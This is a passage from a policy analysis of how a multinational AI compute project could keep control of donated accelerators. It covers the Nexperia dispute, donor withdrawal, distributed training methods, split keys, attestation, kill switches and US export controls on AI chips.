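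| Estonian data embassy | Estonia | Estonia, in a building it doesn't own | Luxembourg's, limited by the agreement |

### How the Netherlands overrode Nexperia's owner

A host state can take control from a foreign owner without taking title, as a recent dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue, according to the Dutch government's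 *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

The Dutch government accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). It wanted to make sure Europe could still get the company's products in an emergency. The act lets ministers give orders in preparation for an emergency, so one need not have begun. A written question in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, concerned which emergency the minister had relied on.

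The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal intervened separately in October, at the request of members of Nexperia's board. It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a temporary director and placed all but one of the shares with an administrator. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, complaining that the judges had made decisions in one day without hearing its side, according to Just Auto.

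The court kept these measures in place in February 2026 and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Yuching Holding still owned the shares and had only lost its majority of votes while the proceedings lasted. Wingtech, however, regards the officials' later plans for the company as expropriation.

Dutch control didn't extend to the factory in China. The Chinese government restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and the Dutch head office stopped supplying the factory with wafers, the silicon discs it turns into finished chips. John Chang, who runs the Chinese business, recalled that its systems went offline and it lost access to head-office data, according to 任 (2026), *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*, on a Chinese state news site. The Chinese business found local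 wafer suppliers and set up its own systems. By August 2026, Chang was saying that almost all of its chip production was local.

The minister suspended the order after seven weeks, calling this a constructive step after talks with China. The court's measures have lasted more than a year, and Chinese courts have responded with their own. In the summer of 2026, a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (Global Times, 2026). Nexperia said this would not affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). The company is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip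 supply chain*).

On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese business to stop interfering with the company (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). The officials it appointed, who are now sounding out investors, say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect split off and that Wingtech controls them (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

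Wingtech still formally owns the whole group, but each side controls roughly what its own country's courts and officials can reach. An AI project with data centres in several countries could split the same way if its members fell out. A new chip could make almost half of its lifetime earnings during a dispute as long as this one.

The Nexperia case is an imperfect comparison because the Netherlands had signed no treaty promising to leave the company alone, and the court found good reasons to doubt that its managers had run it properly. The company also needed a way to avoid American export restrictions. A host state would find it politically harder to override a project that it had helped to found. But the Dutch government intervened over fairly ordinary chips, and a cluster that could train a leading AI model might tempt a government more.

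### Emergencies, recalls, bankruptcies and elections

Suppose Finland is attacked and wants the hall's computing power for its own defence. If the project only rents the space, Finland could probably take it under its emergency powers and pay compensation later. The project could not easily use that money to finish a training run if every other large cluster was busy.

An immunity clause like CERN's would make seizing the machines a breach of a treaty. That should deter a government with a weak reason to take them, because doing so would offend every other member, but it might not stop a government that believed its country's survival was at stake. Finland could also order the power company to disconnect the building without seizing anything. The agreement should therefore cover electricity and network connections as well as the premises.

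A donor might also ask for its chips back in the middle of a run. If one member lends 10,000 of the 50,000 accelerators needed for a 100-day training run and withdraws them on day 40, the remaining 60 days of work take 75. The project keeps its progress because engineers save the model's state regularly. If the member instead gives 30 days' notice on day 40, the delay falls from 15 days to 7.5, and 60 days' notice avoids it entirely. These figures assume that the other 40,000 chips form a complete cluster. If the donor also owned the building or the network, the whole run could stop.

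A year's notice of withdrawal, as on the space station, would cover most training runs. It would also cost the donor money, because the chips would have lost perhaps a quarter of their rental value by the time they were returned. A donor in a hurry might ignore the notice period, so the project could ask for a deposit. At $3 an hour, renting 10,000 replacement chips for the last 60 days would cost about $43 million, about an eighth of what the original chips cost at $35,000 each.

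Such a deposit is better than a fine, because the project would already have the money. The Nexperia ruling shows how a fine can be too small. By Wingtech's account, most obligations carry fines of 5 million euros per violation or per day, up to 100 million for each obligation and 300 million in total. A daily fine would reach the 100 million cap after 20 days. A site with 100,000 accelerators could earn $7.2 million a day by renting them out at $3 an hour each, so a member that wrongly kept the site could pay the daily fine and still make a profit.

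If the owner is a private company, it could go bankrupt. A project that had received only a capacity share might then find that the company's lenders had first claim on the chips and that an administrator wanted to rent them to someone who paid more. A project with title would be in a much better position, because bankruptcy courts generally respect other people's property, but it could still lose the use of its machines for a while. In January 2023 Core Scientific, a bankrupt American data-centre company, agreed to switch off more than 37,000 bitcoin-mining machines belonging to Celsius, a customer that was also bankrupt, after a dispute over electricity costs. Celsius still owned the machines but had nowhere to run them.

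To guard against this, the project could keep a register of serial numbers to prove which chips it owns. It could also ask the company's lenders to agree in advance to honour the capacity share, and reserve the right to run the site itself if the company failed. Lenders would probably charge more for loans on those terms. A government that offers a private company's capacity as its contribution could instead promise to replace any capacity that is lost, much as EuroHPC's host governments promise to cover running costs.

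Elections are harder to plan for, because a new government can do a lot of damage without breaking the agreement. Under the space station treaty, it could leave with a year's notice or persuade its parliament to cut the budget. It could also change domestic law. Canada gave the station treaty effect through an act of parliament, which a later parliament could repeal, and in American courts a new act of Congress overrides an older treaty. Either country would still breach its international obligations unless it withdrew first. The station's partners can send such a dispute to arbitration, but only if those concerned agree.

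If a project takes legal ownership of donated chips and moves them to a protected site, elections in the donor country pose less of a risk, but elections in the host country still pose one. That may be a good reason to choose a host whose main parties all support the project, even if electricity costs more there.

### Should donors keep control?

The most practical reason to leave donors in control is that some governments would refuse to join otherwise. Politicians may find it hard to explain why foreign managers should run a national supercomputer that taxpayers have just paid for. ITER's members do ship expensive reactor parts to France without expecting them back, but a fusion magnet is almost useless without the rest of the reactor, whereas any government could use 10,000 accelerators. States are therefore likely to want more control over chips than over ITER parts, though they may agree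 to give it up for a limited time.

A time limit also makes sense because old chips are hardly worth transferring. The project could take title for the first three years, when chips earn most of their money, and then return them to the donor, who might use them for public research. The project would record a lower value than for a permanent gift because the donor gets the chips back. Donors might object to giving up the chips when they matter most to them, but the project would get much less if it could use the chips only after the donor had finished with them.

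Some governments will want machines in several countries so that the strongest member can't take over. Whether this works depends on each member's share of the computing power. Let s be the largest member's share and m the share needed to finish a leading model in time. The largest member can't finish alone if s < m, and the others can finish without it if 1 − s ≥ m. Both are possible only if s is below one half. If five members hold equal shares, s is 20%, so both are true for any m above 20% and up to 80%.

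Forethought's plan puts half the computing power in the United States. If that is enough to finish a model, the United States could do so alone, and if it isn't, the other members still couldn't finish one without the United States. The United States might not even need the project's machines, because it has so much computing power of its own. Spreading out the hardware can't do much about that, though it could stop one member from seizing most of the project's computing power. Spreading it out would probably work better among the middle-sized countries that the *Blueprint* is meant for.

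Dispersing the hardware can also let each donor hold up the project. A donor could wait until a training run was half finished and then demand more votes, cheaper access or a concession on an unrelated matter. The others might agree, because a delay to the model could hurt them more than giving in. If one donor succeeded, others would be tempted to try the same.

Russia and the United States kept running the International Space Station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because each needed the other's equipment. A donor that left an AI project would also lose something, since the project could cut off the donor's access to finished models. But that threat works only while the donor still wants to be a member. It is weakest when the donor already has a copy of the latest model and thinks it can build the next one alone.

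The project could instead depend less on each site by building a spare. If the CFG budget's 24.5 billion euros of capital costs were divided among five equal sites, a sixth site would add 4.9 billion euros, or 20%. This is expensive insurance, but the spare site could run experiments or serve users until the project needed it for training. A bank deposit would cost much less, but it couldn't replace a lost site if there were no chips to rent.

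Legal title may offer little protection against the state that controls the building. If Wingtech could lose control of an entire company it owned within weeks, a project that owned a few racks of chips on foreign soil might do no better. CERN's record is more encouraging, as it has operated since 1954 without either of its host states, France and Switzerland, seizing its site. But neither has had much reason to want a particle accelerator for itself, so this is weak evidence of how a host would treat a machine with military value. Immunity clauses are easy to add and worth including, but I don't expect them to hold against a government that badly wants the machines.

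Title is still useful against everyone except the host country. In an ordinary year, a landlord, a lender or a bankrupt operator is more likely than an army to interfere with a data centre, and the host's courts would normally enforce the project's title against a landlord, lender or operator. The project needs working machines in another country to protect itself from the host.

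## Whether hardware left in donors' countries can serve one project

Donors can keep their chips at home only if it is technically possible for machines in several countries to train one model together and for members to stop a host from misusing the machines on its soil. Engineers have made good progress on joint training. Some of the tools for restraining a host are missing, and the rest offer the least protection against whoever holds the machines.

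### Why training needs constant exchange

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights. At each step, the cluster processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text slightly better. To share the work, engineers give each group of chips a copy of the model and part of the batch. Each group computes slightly different adjustments, so the groups average them before the next step to keep the copies identical.

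A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers also divide each copy among the chips in a group. Those chips exchange partial results many times per step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists the usual requirements for this: delays of a few millionths of a second, links of hundreds of gigabits per second, identical accelerators, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. Each donor's site might meet these conditions, but five sites in five countries would not meet them as a group.

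Each copy of the model therefore has to stay within one site, and the sites have to average their adjustments over long distances. For a model with one trillion parameters, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 16 terabits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips are idle for eight times as long as they compute, and a run planned for 100 days takes 900. If the sites exchange adjustments only once every 500 steps, the chips compute for 10,000 seconds and are then idle for 160, which is less than 2% of the time.

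The project could also keep exchanging after every step and buy a much faster link.

### Buying a faster link

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, which together draw 10 gigawatts. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about five seconds. With 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre carrying 6,000 terabits per second, the sites could synchronise after each step in about 0.22 seconds. The run would take at most 5% longer than on a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

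The trillion-parameter model needs far less. By Epoch AI's figures, a single pair of optical fibres can carry 51.2 terabits per second, enough to send the 16 terabits in about 0.3 seconds, which is also less than 2% of a 20-second step. At $53,000 a kilometre, burying a new 2,000-kilometre cable would cost about $106 million, roughly the price of 3,000 accelerators. The distance itself adds little delay, because a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in a hundredth of a second.

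Oceans are a bigger obstacle. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, can carry 200 terabits per second. Even if the project had the whole cable to itself, each exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost six seconds, longer than the training step.

Companies already train some models on hardware in more than one place. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are now outgrowing the power and cooling available at single sites. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centres in different regions.

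Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus whenever they can get enough electricity for it. Long links add points of failure, and a future training method might need more communication than they can carry. A cable between countries would also need permits from every country it crosses, and any of those countries could later cut it.

### Exchanging less often

Low-communication training goes back to Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, who work at Google DeepMind. Their method runs in rounds:

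1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for about 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts the next round.

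Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50, and one site moves it to 0.56 while another moves it to 0.52. Simple averaging gives 0.54. DiLoCo adds momentum, so if the parameter also rose in recent rounds, the update carries it a little past 0.54. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging performed poorly.

The copies drift apart during a round, so the result differs from ordinary training and could be worse. In the main test, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better.) Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, and the trillion-parameter example is 2,500 times as large.

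Later versions also reduce how much the sites send. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece at each step while the chips keep calculating. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) sends only one in every 64 adjustments, rounded to two bits, with a 12-bit label for its position. Each site saves what it left out and adds it to a later round. For the trillion-parameter model, this compression would cut the time to send each site's update over the 100-gigabit link from 160 seconds to just over two.

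### How well it works on larger models

Lidin and colleagues trained a model of 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join or leave. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 84.3% to the other model's 80.6%. The data and training recipes also differed, so these scores don't show how much distance alone affected the results.

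The run was the largest of its kind, yet by a standard rule of thumb it used only about a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) argues that the main obstacle for such groups is getting enough chips, since they still have many ways to save bandwidth. Governments with large data centres would have less trouble getting enough chips.

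Google's setting is closer to the donors'. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with ordinary methods. In a separate comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with the paper's method and 70.1% with ordinary training.

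Other tests found much larger losses. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model across three supercomputers with different hardware, networks and job queues, as donated public machines would probably have. Communication added only 6% to the running time, but perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training in one place. Sites dropped out four times without any loss of data. The paper calls the value of such training today "operational rather than competitive", because it lets researchers combine small amounts of computer time that they couldn't otherwise use together.

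*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for eight chips on slow consumer connections of 100 megabits per second:

| Steps between exchanges | Share of time the chips are busy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

The loss of quality here is far greater than the 2.9% in the 2023 tests, so a project can't assume that 500 steps between exchanges will barely reduce its own model's quality.

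The loss also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that a project using eight sites would need 50% more computing power than one using a single site to get an equally good model. If the computing power needed rises by the same factor with each eightfold increase in sites, five sites would need about 37% more than one.

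That is probably too pessimistic for a very large model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, reports that the method works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a version for models of more than 100 billion parameters. But the favourable Google comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, and the project would be spending billions on the assumption that the trend continues.

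If the 37% were right, it would add about 9 billion euros to the 24.5 billion of capital costs in the CFG budget, so a few hundred million for fibre looks cheap. I would therefore lay or lease fibre to connect a handful of large sites on one continent, and keep low-communication training for places that good links can't reach or for the years before the cable is ready.

If a cluster is divided into separate groups, a broken chip halts only its own group. In a simulation with 300,000 chips that each fail about once a year, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that ordinary training did useful work 80% of the time, compared with 96% when the chips were divided into eight groups. A single campus could get the same benefit by dividing up its own chips, so this is a weak argument for spreading them over several countries.

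### Mixing different chips

Chips that share one copy of the model have to be the same type, but different sites can use different types. This suits donors, since each could contribute a cluster of one type. Faster sites may still have to wait for slower ones each time they exchange updates.

Google tested a way around this with two generations of its own chips. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added some further variation. When every group had to wait for all the others, the system did useful work 84% of the time. The researchers then had a central program give late groups only a short grace period, combine the updates it had received, and give more weight to groups that had processed more text. This raised the share of time spent on useful work to 100% without lowering average scores on text, and scores on images barely changed. Without the grace period,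 the average score on images fell from 37.6% to 25.7%.

Both generations came from the same company and ran the same software. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that sites belonging to different institutions tend to differ more, in software as well as in chips. AMD has shown that DiLoCo runs on its MI300 chips, so the method doesn't depend on Nvidia. Meta uses Nvidia and AMD chips alongside its own designs to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) covers how to get good training performance from the AMD chips. It has 58 authors, which gives some idea of the work involved. A project that also accepted Huawei chips would have to do similar work for a third maker.

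The machines would also have to produce nearly the same results for the same calculation. Small rounding differences between chips are normal, but a bug at one site could send bad updates to the shared model for days before anyone noticed. A cautious project might accept only two or three types of chip for training and use the rest for other work.

### Work that is easy to spread out

A lot of AI computing needs little communication between sites. A data centre that answers users' questions needs one copy of the model, which takes 160 seconds to send over the 100-gigabit link. After that, the data centre sends and receives mostly text. Researchers can also test ideas on small models at a single site.

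Generating training data is similar. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. The sites that generate attempts can use a version of the model a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model of 32 billion parameters. These machines used four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training.

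At that ratio, a project with 100,000 accelerators could leave 80,000 in members' countries and put 20,000 on a central campus. The ratio comes from one fairly small run, and the right split would change with the training method. Still, this seems the best use for donated machines that are old, far apart or of an unusual make. Europe's 13,824 A100s could do useful work for the project without joining a large training run.

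### Every site gets a copy of the model

Low-communication training, data generation and serving users all put a complete, up-to-date copy of the model at each site. A donor that keeps its chips at home therefore also has the project's most valuable product in its own country, and could leave the project and take the model with it.

How much a host country gains by leaving the project with a copy of a partly trained model depends on its computing power. Suppose the training run has 60 days left. A host with a fifth of the project's machines would need 300 days to finish on those machines alone, and a host with half would need 120. A host that also has large clusters outside the project might finish sooner than the remaining members.

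The project could instead divide the model so that no site has all of it. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, by compressing the partial results sent between machines by up to a hundredfold. That model is far smaller than one with a trillion parameters, and several hosts could still combine their parts. For now, a project that trains across several countries needs another way to protect the model.

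### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, "if technically feasible", so that unlocking them takes the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States could not unlock the model alone and any four founders could keep it locked.

The mathematics has existed since 1979. The simplest version needs two members to agree. Draw a straight line on a graph so that its height at x = 0 is the secret key, and give each member a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and read off the key, but infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single member learns nothing. For six out of nine, the project would use a curve of the form

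y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where k is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any six points determine the curve, while five leave every value of k possible. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes this exact.)

Split keys prevent a host, a thief or a minority of members from opening a finished model in storage. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a training run uses them constantly. Once six members have unlocked the model on a host's machines, split keys can't stop the host from saving a copy. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but so far they are much too slow to train a large model.

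### Checking machines from another country

Remote attestation lets a member abroad verify which software a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it loads. The member sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the fingerprint. The member then checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old signed response.

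Confidential computing protects the model while the chip is using it. It encrypts data moving between chips, and the hardware stops other programs, including the administrator's, from reading the data during the calculation. Members could release the model's key only to machines that had just proved they were running the approved software, and the key would decrypt the model only inside the hardware's protected area.

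Confidential computing and remote attestation are both available in 2026. Nvidia has offered them since the H100, and the leading makers of server processors have their own versions. They give good protection against a curious administrator or a hacker who breaks in over the network. Protecting a training run on thousands of chips is harder than protecting one server, because every connection between the machines must also be secure.

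Hardware protections are much weaker against a host state. Academic researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the protection on several leading server processors, and in some cases could make a compromised machine pass its checks. Processor makers generally regard physical attacks as outside the scope of these protections. A government that had seized a building would have plenty of time and the help of its intelligence agencies. It would need to break into only a few dozen chips, since that is enough to hold a full copy of the model.

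The members also have to trust the manufacturer, which for most accelerators is an American company. Forethought wants technical safeguards mainly to prevent the United States from taking over the data centres after the project has built AGI. Yet an American government willing to do that might also order the manufacturer to certify machines that should fail the test. Members could ask for independent inspection of the chip design and of how the company stores its signing keys, but no member could easily replace the company.

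Attestation doesn't show whether a site is doing its work honestly, because the approved software might be running on the wrong data. Lidin and colleagues faced this problem because they let strangers join their training run. Their system applies some of the incoming updates to the model and measures whether it improves on small samples of text. Participants get a negative score if their update helps more on random text than on the text assigned to them, which catches those who copy others' work. The system also scales each update relative to the typical size, so no participant can dominate the average. A multinational project could use the same checks to count members' contributions, but the checks would probably miss a carefully hidden change that left average performance the same.

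### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known address sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of fibre, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 200 kilometres away. With a trusted computer in Helsinki, such a reply would rule out St Petersburg, about 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to sign replies on a machine near the trusted computer.

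Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that can help customers locate their chips, and bills in the US Congress would make location checks compulsory. These checks would help a project notice that donated accelerators had gone to another country. They would not help if the host seized a data centre and left the chips in place, which is the more likely threat here.

### Who can press the off switch

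The kill switches in Forethought's plan would have to work against the host's will. It is already possible to turn off a computer remotely if the host allows it, but a switch that still works after the host withdraws permission is much harder to build. If the switch relies on an "off" command sent over the internet, the host can keep the machines running by disconnecting them first.

The more robust design requires each chip to receive a fresh licence signed by the members, perhaps every week, and to stop working without one. Cutting the cable would then prevent renewal, and the chips would shut down when their licences expired. A weekly licence would give a defector at most seven days of further use, while a monthly one might let it finish a training run that was nearly complete.

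No major company is publicly known to sell accelerators with a shared licence of this kind, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches. The project could use existing tools to build a weaker version, in which members release the model's key for each work session. A host that lost the members' approval could still use the chips for itself, but couldn't easily load the project's model unless it had saved a copy. Even a switch built into the chips might fail if a government had enough time to alter the hardware.

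The members would also have to decide how many of them must agree to shut down the machines, which Forethought doesn't specify. If any one of nine founders can do it, and each has a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the project has a 17% chance of a needless shutdown every year. Any founder could also threaten a shutdown to get its way. If six have to agree, needless shutdowns become rare, but the defector and three allies could block a shutdown.

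Requiring six signatures to renew each licence would reverse the default. The machines would stop unless six members wanted them to continue, so any four could halt the project by doing nothing. I expect governments would accept this for a model they thought was dangerous but resist it for a data centre that also ran their hospitals' software.

The switches would do little against the United States if it had a copy of the weights, because it could run them on its many chips outside the project. Keeping the weights secret from the United States would therefore matter more than being able to disable the hardware.

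### Nothing can force a donor to keep running

These tools all make machines or models less useful to a member that breaks the agreement, but none can make a member keep supplying computing power. A donor that wants to stop can turn off the electricity, and if the other members withhold the permission its chips need to run, neither the donor nor the project can use them.

A switch that disables the machines would not deter a donor that wants to delay the project and has no interest in using them itself, because disabling them would cause the delay it wants. The switch is more of a deterrent to a donor that hopes to take over the data centre, but only if that donor believes it can't get around the protections.

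Low-communication training would help somewhat, because losing one site would slow the run without stopping it. In tests of Douillard's system, training continued after entire groups of chips dropped out, and the groups rejoined when they were available again. An ordinary run over fast links would at least have to pause while engineers rearranged the work, and the remaining sites might need new connections if the lost one had been passing data between them.

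But Google's version relies on a central program to combine the updates, and the country that hosts it could halt training for everyone. The program runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than training does, so the project could keep a backup in another member state. The project should also store recent encrypted copies of the model in at least two countries, with the key split among the members. Otherwise, a donor that left with the only current version could set the others back by weeks, even if it had supplied only a small part of the hardware.

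## What United States export rules allow a donor to give

A government that owns 10,000 accelerators may still need US permission to give them away. US export law applies to certain goods wherever they are, including nearly every accelerator that a project outside China would want. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on chips. Most of these rules require a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse, rather than banning transfers entirely.

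### Why the rules bind donors outside the United States

Suppose Japan buys 10,000 Nvidia accelerators and gives them to a project in France. Nvidia designs the chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them, and they may never enter the United States.

American goods remain subject to US export law after they leave the country. Sending them from one foreign country to another, known as re-export, can need a licence, and so can giving them a new user or purpose within one foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also control chips made abroad under its "foreign direct product" rule, which covers foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS issued in January 2025, contains a version for AI chips, with one test for the product and another for its destination. BIS has since withdrawn most of the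 *AI Diffusion Rule* but kept the worldwide reach of the AI chip version, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Almost every factory outside China that can make advanced chips uses American equipment, so even an accelerator designed in France would probably fall under US rules.

BIS would find it hard to punish the Japanese government, but it can fine the server manufacturer, the data centre operator or Nvidia. It can also put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, which cuts the organisation off from most American technology. A project that needs new chips every few years would have to take that threat seriously.

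### How BIS measures a chip

Many of the rules depend on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS introduced in 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

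989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, because 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it uses shorter numbers. BIS doesn't count the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

The figures below use chipmakers' published speeds. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a trained model. The last column uses a threshold from the newest rule.

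| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 334 |

### Sales to China and to Chinese companies abroad

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Every chip in the table except the B200 is under both limits.

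Among other conditions, the exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States, so a company that has shipped 400,000 H200s for use there could send at most 200,000. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

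The change applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal for re-exports, so Japan would probably be refused a licence to send H200s from Osaka to Shanghai, even though Nvidia might get one to send identical chips from the United States. In theory, a state that wanted to equip a Chinese site would therefore have a better chance of getting a licence if it ordered new chips from the United States than if it donated chips it already had.

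The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also presumes it will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China. In May 2026 some exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence for such sales. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) confirmed that they did. The requirement dates from November 2023 and covers any entity that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or in the arms-embargoed group of more than 20 countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese state company that offered to run a site for the project in Dubai would therefore need a licence for the chips.

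The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy creates ambiguity, is hard to enforce and lets China train better models than it otherwise could.

### When remote use started to count

For years, Chinese companies could rent H100s that they couldn't buy. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A project could therefore have given a Chinese member cloud credits or a share of capacity even when it couldn't give that member chips.

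The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, removes most of this freedom by attaching a licence requirement to the chips, without declaring that remote use is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed group or Macau. That is 758 H100s, which would cost about $27 million at $35,000 each. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the chips.

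The new rule covers data centres "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where their customers have their headquarters. Some press summaries get this scope wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on data centres in the embargoed countries themselves, but chips sent there already needed a licence.

Morrison Foerster points out that data centres count as one if they are linked so that they share work and copy data. If five linked sites each gave Chinese companies the use of 200 H100s, each would provide only 3.2 million TPP, but the total of 15.8 million would be over the limit. Distributed training would let donors keep their chips at home, but it could also mean that all their sites are counted together against a single threshold.

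The rule also applies when a chip's use changes later. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold three years after it opened, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Operators that provided this much computing before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future supplies. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

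Oddly, BIS presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants to install its own H200s in Malaysia, but considers the case on its merits if the company wants to rent the same number from a Malaysian operator.

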